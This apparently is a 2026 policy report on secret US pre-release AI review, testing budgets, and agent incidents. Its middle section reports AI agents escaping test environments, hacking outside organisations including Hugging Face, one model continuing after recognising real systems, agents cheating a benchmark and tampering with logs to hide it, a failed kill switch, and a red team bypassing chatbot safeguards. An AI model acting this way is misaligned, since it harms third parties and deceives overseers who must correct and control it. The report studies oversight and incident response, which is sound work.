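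Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" now governs AI, and that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen. It also points out that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July, OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. People working to prevent a repeat could read those accounts but could not find out whether the government's review tests for such behaviour. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or its threshold.

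The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the text. The AI researcher Gary Marcus published samples. They showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four defendants, refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records the office had found, based on the government's index.

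| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, such as the customer lists that the government says it drew the trusted partners from. Exemption 5 covers privileged material, including legal advice and internal discussion before a decision.

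The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have since classified all or part of it, or the remark may have been careless. Exemption 5 is also a doubtful basis for withholding the framework, because the privilege for internal discussion generally covers advice given before a decision, not the finished policy. The government has a better case for keeping the list of partners secret, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose targets. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

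According to the index, by 25 June the government was telling companies which partners it had cleared, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could use the most capable models before they had finished writing the rules.

The index gives less information about legal authority. The only record the government identified on that subject was the draft order, which included discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) concludes that the scheme has no legal authority "of any kind". This goes too far, because agencies do not necessarily need a specific law to invite companies to cooperate, although they would need one to punish a company for refusing.

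### Whether the benchmark should be secret

The administration has said little in public to defend the secrecy. The Daily Signal mentions two reasons, national security and a framework that was still changing. There are better arguments for keeping the benchmark itself secret.

A good test of hacking ability would probably include unpublished flaws, since a model cannot have memorised their solutions. Publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws to attackers. Detailed results could help attackers too. If the NSA reported that a certain model reliably broke into one brand of industrial controller, criminals would know which model to use and what to attack.

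Developers can also train a model for a test they know. This usually raises the score, but here a developer might want a lower one. A company that hoped to avoid a month's delay could adjust the version it submitted until it scored just below a published threshold, which is much harder to do when the threshold is secret.

These are arguments for hiding the tasks, the detailed results and perhaps the threshold, but not for hiding how a company applies, who reviews its model or how it can challenge a mistake. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told the Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

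The case against keeping the NSA's benchmark secret is that only people with clearances can find any errors in it, and hacking tests have often had errors. The Center's tests sometimes counted cheating as success, and its two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 do not match.

Such errors matter more when there is a threshold, because a small difference in score can change a model's status. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model would solve 45% of all relevant tasks. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model would reach the threshold by luck roughly one time in six. With 400 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the chance falls to about one in 40. A model with a true rate of 55% would have a similar chance of wrongly falling short. The NSA has not published the number of tasks, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases is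 closer to the truth.

The computing budget also matters, since the same model could exceed the threshold with a large budget but not with a small one.

Testers can keep their tasks private without hiding everything else. UK AISI used mostly private tasks of its own to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but still published the model's scores by difficulty level. The NSA could disclose the number of tasks, the budget and the margin of error without exposing any flaws. Outsiders could then judge whether the benchmark was large enough to support the decisions that depend on it, though they still could not check individual tasks.

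### The NSA as both author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects instead that no independent expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Even if secrecy were fully justified, people with security clearances who work outside the NSA could check its findings without making them public. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do this and that the agencies keep the final decision.

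The NSA shares responsibility for developing the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult other officials before making a determination. But these officials are all part of the same administration, and the director does not have to follow their advice.

Mistakes can matter even in a voluntary scheme. If the NSA wrongly finds that a model is below the threshold, the developer may release it to everyone without giving defenders a head start. If the NSA wrongly finds that a model is above the threshold, the developer loses at most 30 days under the scheme. That limit is less reassuring since June, when the government showed that it could take a model off the market by other means.

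Time is a stronger reason for having the NSA do the work alone. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add delay and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Still, a one-week outside check would use almost a quarter of a 30-day review. The NSA could reduce the delay by asking for a second opinion only when a model's score is close to the threshold, where a mistake is most likely.

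The Center could already provide some of this independent checking, since its agreements with five developers let it test many of the same models before release. A large difference between its results and the NSA's would suggest that one of them had made a mistake. But someone has to compare the results, and NSPM-11 removed the rule that required agencies to share theirs with the Center.

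## AI agents that left company test environments, and the federal response, July to December 2026

In July 2026, while federal agencies were still drafting the voluntary framework for reviewing new models, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in their hacking tests had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. Such unprompted intrusion is the threat that tests of hacking ability are least suited to measure.

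### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of advanced hacking. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face dated the hacking to 9–13 July and counted more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The models reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face did not know at first whether they had affected customer data. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

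Hugging Face's security team noticed and stopped the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on American AI models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model. Those safeguards were meant to hinder attackers.

OpenAI took longer to find out. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had hacked it, without saying whose. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, writes that OpenAI realised the agent was its own only after this announcement. OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. The two companies first discussed the hack on about 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

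OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity and that Reuters' story contained several inaccuracies, which it did not specify. The two accounts may not conflict, since OpenAI's staff could have found the evidence in their own logs after Hugging Face's announcement prompted them to look.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that, weeks before the breach, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

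### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into a total of three outside organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in test environments from the security company Irregular.

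The instructions said that the models had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models mostly took real computers for part of the exercise. They reacted differently to signs that the computers were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.
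- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. The model had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

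Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description seems fair for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had the evidence it needed to stop. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the break-ins happened | 9–13 July | April or later |
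| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in its review of 23–24 July |
| Time before the developer knew | At least a week | Up to about three months |
| When the developer contacted the victims | About 20 July | From 27 July |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and other victims may not know either. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and that many researchers at AI companies think there could have been hundreds or even thousands over the summer. These numbers are guesses, but they are hard to rule out when neither the developer nor the victim notices an incident.

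Occasional checks of the records would probably not find such incidents. If reviewers had read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, their chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000 records. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test because there is too much for people to read.

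### What the government knew before the public

No public evidence shows that any federal body detected the incidents. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own role. The FBI therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI's role became public, but it may not have known of that role. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face contacted the FBI before its 16 July announcement.

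OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its 21 July announcement, according to one unnamed source cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. The official did not say when the briefing took place.

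Anthropic wrote that it had told Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of the software library about the incidents. Its post does not mention any federal agency, so the government may have learned of them beforehand or from the post.

No law required either company to tell the government. Axios reported in September that Congress had not specified what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. It also reported that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face, and that the White House's framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The European Union does require developers of the most powerful models, which can include American companies, to report serious incidents to regulators.

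### How outsiders investigated OpenAI

OpenAI chose who would investigate. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done on the affected networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, to study the models' behaviour. Platformer points out that OpenAI gave outside researchers access voluntarily.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concentrated on the week of 7–13 July, so they learned less about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI could withhold information from their 91-page report, but the researchers wrote that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing "important to our conclusions", according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This is reassuring about the redactions, but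 it doesn't show whether three people found everything that mattered in six days.

Chris Painter gave the main findings to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and METR published the text as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) describes the hearing. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

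Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this larger effort. In July, OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. A model that tries to mislead its supervisors is harder to control than one that only goes too far in pursuit of a test answer. The public might not have learned about the attempted concealment without the outside investigators.

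Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known groups such as METR and Redwood, and should use established security firms. Those firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, but they have less experience working out why a language model did something. OpenAI sensibly used both kinds of expert. The bigger weakness is that the company under investigation decided which outside experts to admit, for how long, and what they could publish.

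On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker to call the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry in September. According to Axios, he called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that its report left out important details. Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, and Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked about restrictions on the outside investigators, according to TechSpot. Hawley said Altman declined to appear at the hearing.

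Existing law may be of limited use to federal investigators. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is difficult when software acts on its own. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if it was not careless and did not intend the harm. On 29 September, a non-profit legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

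### The pact of 29 September

On the day of that lawsuit, President Trump announced that the heads of the largest American technology companies had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies promise to have internal controls to make sure their technology behaves as intended, and to fix it promptly when it does not. They also agree to have external auditors check that the controls and monitoring work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

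This promise directly addresses the events of the summer, but the pact sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Trump said a board would oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it. ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

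A public promise can still have some effect, because customers, investors and senators can now ask a company who its auditor is. But they can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one if nobody publishes the results.

### The practices of 16 October

In October, the Center, the NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the advice applies especially to models before release and to those with reduced safeguards.

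The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions by a hijacked agent do not count, because the attacker instructed them. The incident need not involve hacking or harm to an outsider, so an unauthorised payment could qualify. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

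OpenAI's case clearly fits this definition. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the company had told its models to break into something and had set no limits on where they could look. The word "implicit" probably covers them, since any reasonable operator would expect a model to stay out of strangers' computers. But a company wanting to keep its incident count low could argue that its model had followed instructions.

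The ten practices fall into five stages, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong in the summer.

| Stage | Main advice | What happened in the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, and restrict communication between agents | OpenAI's agents shared a message board, and Anthropic's instructions did not say where to stop |
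| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works | OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with logs, and Anthropic missed its first incidents for months |
| Respond | Keep evidence and shut down undesired activity | Hawley accused OpenAI of doing too little once its staff knew |
| Recover | Verify containment before agents resume work | OpenAI's tests continued after early warning signs |
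| Report | Work with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | OpenAI and Hugging Face did not discuss the attack for about a week after it ended |

The guidance combines ordinary security practice, such as limiting access to a list of approved sites, with advice specific to AI. It advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their test environments frequently, and to test their controls with people as well as AI systems. According to Johnson, it also asks senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies deferred two difficult subjects: how to score the severity of an incident, and how to use AI to test controls where a mistake could harm critical systems.

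The practices are not binding, and no federal inspector checks whether companies follow them. As in the September pact, independent auditors hired by the company are supposed to do that. Even notifying the government is voluntary. Still, the document gives auditors a common list to work from, and a court might use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

The agencies published it 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a joint document by three agencies. They had a head start because the 2025 AI Action Plan had directed the government to prepare for AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon presented the problem at a NIST workshop on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST's November report on the workshop lists updating its general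 cyber incident guidelines as future work.

### Why a test before release comes too late

Senator Maria Cantwell cited the Hugging Face attack at a hearing when she asked about the need for strong federal testing, the Senate Commerce Committee reported. But the kind of federal testing that existed in July would not have prevented the attack. The Center's agreements and the June executive order both concern models that companies intend to release. OpenAI never planned to release its prototype, which was for internal research only, so neither would have led the company to submit it for testing.

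A review can also cover the wrong risk, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The limits on its release in late June applied to customers and did not restrict OpenAI's use of the model on its own network, where the company ran thousands of agents with reduced safeguards.

A model can cause harm even earlier, while a company is still training it. In late September TechSpot ran the headline "OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed". Federal testers who receive a nearly finished model months later can measure its abilities, but they can't undo anything it has already done.

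Pre-release tests also differ from the conditions in which the incidents happened. A tester who runs one agent at a time will not see agents coordinate on a message board. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. If the Center ran each of its 285 capture-the-flag tasks ten times in an environment with the same faults, it would have only about an 11% chance of seeing at least one such break-in. It would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

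Tests of ability are still useful because they show how strong containment has to be. UK AISI had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that such abilities carry over to real systems. The attack is evidence that good results on a cyber range can reflect real ability, but it was a single case involving a very large number of agents.

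At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, recommended that independent evaluators examine models throughout their development. This would address the problem of timing, but it is much more intrusive than a test before release. Evaluators would need regular access to unfinished models, internal logs and the networks on which the agents run, and they would have to repeat their work as each model changed during training. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that stricter limits could help China catch up. That objection applies more to pausing development than to letting evaluators observe it, although frequent checks would slow companies somewhat.

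METR has proposed a smaller step, in which companies would log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The investigations would come after the harm, but the warning signs at OpenAI suggest that investigating small incidents could prevent larger ones. The proposal would work only if companies noticed the incidents.

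Federal testers face the same danger, because they often test models with reduced safeguards and the Center's hacking tests allow some internet access. The October practices are for any organisation that tests such agents, including the Center and the NSA. Neither agency appears to have announced a search of its old test records like the one in which Anthropic found its three incidents.

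## Staff, money and model access compared with the companies, 2024 to 2026

To search its old test records for break-ins, as Anthropic did in July, the Center would have to take people and computing time away from testing new models. The limit on its regular budget was the same in 2026 as in 2024, although the number of developers it has agreements with rose from two to five. Those companies have far more money, and they decide which of their models federal testers see. The NSA is much better off than the Center and has secret knowledge that the companies lack.

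### The Center's budget

For 2024, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the Center but cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. House members Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

The limit for 2026 was again $10 million. Under the statement that accompanied the spending bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through the Center. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the Center and still comply. House members asked the leaders of the Appropriations Committee in April 2026 to fund NIST's AI work fully in 2027 (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI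 Funding*).

The Center also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology. The General Services Administration, which houses the fund, announced the award in July 2024 (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). Transformer describes the money as a loan split across two years, which gives the Center about $15 million in 2026. Stevens called it a "one-time grant". Either way, the money will run out, and the Center's funding will return to $10 million unless Congress passes one of the bills that would raise it.

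NIST's main research account grew by $392 million in 2026, to about $1.2 billion, but the whole increase went to outside projects chosen by Congress. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) shows that $405.3 million of the account was for these projects, while funding for the laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

The administration has funded other AI work. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million for each of the programme's 278 projects, nearly twice the Center's annual appropriation, though a project may last several years.

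| Item | Amount | Multiple of the Center's appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| The Center's appropriation, 2026 | up to $10 million | 1 |
| The same with half the modernisation money | about $15 million | 1.5 |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement, 2026 | at least $55 million | 5.5 |
| Free use of Claude that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing | up to $100 million | 10 |
| Outside projects in NIST's research account, 2026 | $405.3 million | 41 |
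| Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | over 500 |

The offer probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the company would have valued the credits at customer prices. Even so, one company could offer defenders ten times the Center's yearly appropriation in a single programme.

By a rough calculation, testing could quickly use up the Center's money. UK AISI has given models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges. If a model used that many tokens per attempt and made ten attempts at each of the Center's 285 capture-the-flag tasks, at an average of $1 per million tokens, testing it would cost $285,000 (285 × 10 × 100 × $1). Testing two models a month would cost about $6.8 million a year, more than two-thirds of the appropriation, before staff pay. The Center would pay less if developers let it use their models for free, but it has to rent chips to run Chinese open-weight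 models.

### Why the British figures differ

Two published comparisons of the Center with UK AISI seem inconsistent. In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the Center's, while an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November put the British institute's budget at about eight times the Center's.

The two ratios differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer's ratio of almost six is based on $15 million, which includes half of the modernisation money, while the Associated Press's ratio of eight is based only on the $10 million appropriation. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to just under $90 million. The ratio of eight is better for judging what Congress provides every year, and the ratio of six for judging what the Center could spend in 2026.

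The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in budget. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Transformer puts its staff at more than three times the Center's. The Center therefore has at most about 33 people. If it has 30, it can spend about $500,000 per employee this year and about $330,000 once the modernisation money runs out, compared with $800,000 to $900,000 at UK AISI. UK AISI can therefore probably buy much more computing time for each tester, although its budget may include grants to outside researchers.

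### Hiring and keeping testers

The Center's staff is small, but Transformer reports that people in Washington widely consider its technical talent among the strongest in the city. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

A team of about 30 cannot easily replace anyone who leaves. If the only two people who know how to build cyber ranges both leave for a company, the Center may have to stop that kind of testing for months. The Associated Press reported departures in November without giving a number. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October to have three senior officials of the Center, about a tenth of its staff, report to the White House.

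Federal pay makes replacements hard to find. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that in salary and shares. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that began in December 2025, hires technologists for two-year terms but also pays far less than the companies. It could supply engineers to build and run test environments. However, recruits may wait months for a security clearance, and some will hope to join an AI company after their two years, which gives them a reason not to embarrass a possible employer.

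Some specialists will accept lower pay for interesting work. The Star describes Davies, a computer scientist on UK AISI's red team, who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. A job at the Center offers similar work but less security, because the administration can reorganise the Center at any time. The White House also removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, which may discourage others from leaving the companies for government.

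UK AISI has also been better at bringing in people from the intelligence services. Transformer reports that it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as interim director. British testers can therefore get expertise in both AI testing and espionage from colleagues, whereas most of the US government's experts in the two fields work for different agencies.

### CISA's staff losses

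CISA had about 3,400 employees at the end of the Biden administration and has since lost more than 1,000, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). That loss is more than 30 times the Center's entire staff.

CISA's budget fell by about 13%, compared with about 30% for its staff. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* reports that the 2026 spending bill provided $2.6 billion, down from about $3 billion when President Trump returned to office. In a statement with the bill, members of Congress told CISA to keep enough people to carry out its legal duties, with at least ten regional offices and one cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory.

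In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Congress he wanted to hire 600 people for CISA. That would replace at most 60% of those who left. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, said he was willing to work on it but had not received a formal request. The administration's 2027 budget proposed further cuts. CISA expected to have made nearly 200 job offers by the end of June. Former employees told CyberScoop that the way the administration had treated staff could put off applicants.

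These losses reduce the government's ability to act on test results more than its ability to produce them, because CISA has no large programme for testing AI models. When a test shows that a new model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, somebody has to tell the water companies that use the controller and help them install a fix. Small utilities and rural hospitals depend most on that help because they have few security staff.

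### What companies share and what they keep

The Center now has access to models from five developers, often with reduced safeguards. Its testers have sometimes had much more access. For example, Anthropic let them see how its filters scored each attack.

A company's own testers can examine a model throughout its training and watch how people use it afterwards, but federal testers usually see a nearly finished model for a short time. The agreements' published terms set no minimum period. Developers can keep models for internal use only, such as the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. They also control outside investigations, as METR's six days at OpenAI showed.

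Federal access may be wider than the public agreements suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models, and they may include ones whose delays were already public, such as GPT-5.6, so the report is weak evidence of a larger secret programme. If the report is right, though, the NSA sees far more than the 30-day review in the June executive order suggests.

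The government still relies on companies to tell it that a model exists before anyone can ask to test it, and no public rule requires them to do so for internal models. This is a more basic limit than money, because a better-funded Center could buy more computing time but could not download OpenAI's internal models.

Britain's UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to job candidates, but like the Center, it cannot require companies to provide them. The Center can make up for some of its shortages by testing jointly with UK AISI, as it did with Kimi K3, but that help is not guaranteed. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models.

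### Whether the British find more

The companies' system cards (safety reports) for their June 2026 models credit UK AISI, but not the Center, with finding vulnerabilities, as Transformer pointed out. This seems to show that the Center is much less effective than UK AISI.

This could happen partly by chance. Suppose the Center's testers are as good as the British ones but a third as numerous, so they find one flaw for every three the British find. Each listed flaw then has a 75% chance of being British. A list of five flaws would include none from the Center about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and two such lists would both omit it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). These figures assume that each flaw is found independently. In practice, one team often finds several flaws at once with the same method, which makes a list with only one team's findings more likely.

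The Center may also have spent its limited time measuring models' hacking ability with the safeguards off, whereas a system card typically mentions outsiders who got past the safeguards. Any classified findings would not appear in a public document. Officials had told the Center by 9 June to stop publishing its reports, which may have made it reluctant to let companies publish its findings.

OpenAI publicly credited the Center in 2025 with finding the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that the Center's staff could find serious problems. The 2026 safety reports are reasonable evidence that the British institute contributed more to them than the Center did, but much weaker evidence that its testers are more skilled. They don't show what the Center told the companies or the White House in private.

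### Laboratories and contractors

The Center can borrow experts it cannot afford to employ, for instance from the Energy Department's laboratories through the TRAINS Taskforce. But Transformer notes that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Genesis Mission depends on AI succeeding as a scientific tool. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its research has some reason to avoid a dispute with that company over a test result.

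In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million partnership with MITRE for two new AI centres (Lamb, 2026, *NIST Invests in Manufacturing, Cybersecurity, and Small Businesses*). That is twice what Congress lets NIST spend on the Center in a year. One of the new centres is meant to protect critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. The law firm King & Spalding says the two centres will promote the use of AI agents and improve evaluations. These aims can conflict, for example if an evaluator finds that an agent is too easy to hijack for a power company to use safely.

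In February 2025 the Center signed a research and development agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. In October 2026 Scale published the resulting benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

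Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. On average, the models answered about half correctly, and the best scored about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is just under four points, so the set is large enough to show moderate differences between models. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it.

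The government chose chemistry as the subject, so the benchmark did not add to its tests of hacking. It took 20 months from the agreement to publication. The Center replaced its main hacking tests twice within a year because models had become too capable for them, so a hacking benchmark that took 20 months could be out of date when it appeared. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build more benchmarks in any field the government cares about. Later ones might be quicker, since the two sides now know how to work together.

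Scale has two conflicts of interest. It sells services to AI companies, so it may be helping to test its own customers' products. Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Both companies would profit if Scale's tests became the federal standard. The Center could limit the risk by keeping the final questions to itself and marking the answers on its own computers. Fenkell said the government must analyse the results and make policy itself, but whoever writes the questions also affects which models look dangerous.

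NIST also lists an agreement between the Center and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without seeing it directly. Such software could help when a developer does not want to hand over its model and the Center does not want to hand over its secret test questions, which the developer could train on. More money would not solve this problem. In principle, the software could run the questions on the model and show each side only the score. For a hacking test, however, the Center's testers also need to read the full record of the test to find out whether the model cheated, and that record would reveal the task to anyone else who could see it.

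These arrangements also take up the time of the Center's small staff, who have to manage each agreement and check the partner's work. NIST's list also includes an agreement with the General Services Administration under which the Center helps evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy. That adds work, and nothing on the list indicates that it came with more staff.

### What the NSA has and the companies lack

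The comparison looks quite different if it includes the NSA, which has tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors working at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Most of them do not test AI models, so the total is a poor guide to the size of the NSA's testing team, which is not public. VandeHei goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to red-team top models, because the Center found a serious attack on ChatGPT Agent and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

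But the NSA can answer questions that a company cannot. If a model writes an exploit for a widely used router, the developer can check whether it works. The NSA may also know whether a foreign service already has a similar exploit, which military networks use that router, and whether an intruder would get caught. Without this knowledge, a company could overrate an exploit that adds nothing to what China can already do, or underrate one that opens a system foreign spies have failed to enter for years.

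To learn any of this from the NSA, a company needs employees with clearances and an approved place to read secret documents. The agency also watches foreign spies who want to steal the companies' models. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was working with the companies against these spies. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work on encryption. The companies currently protect that work themselves.

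### The cryptography case

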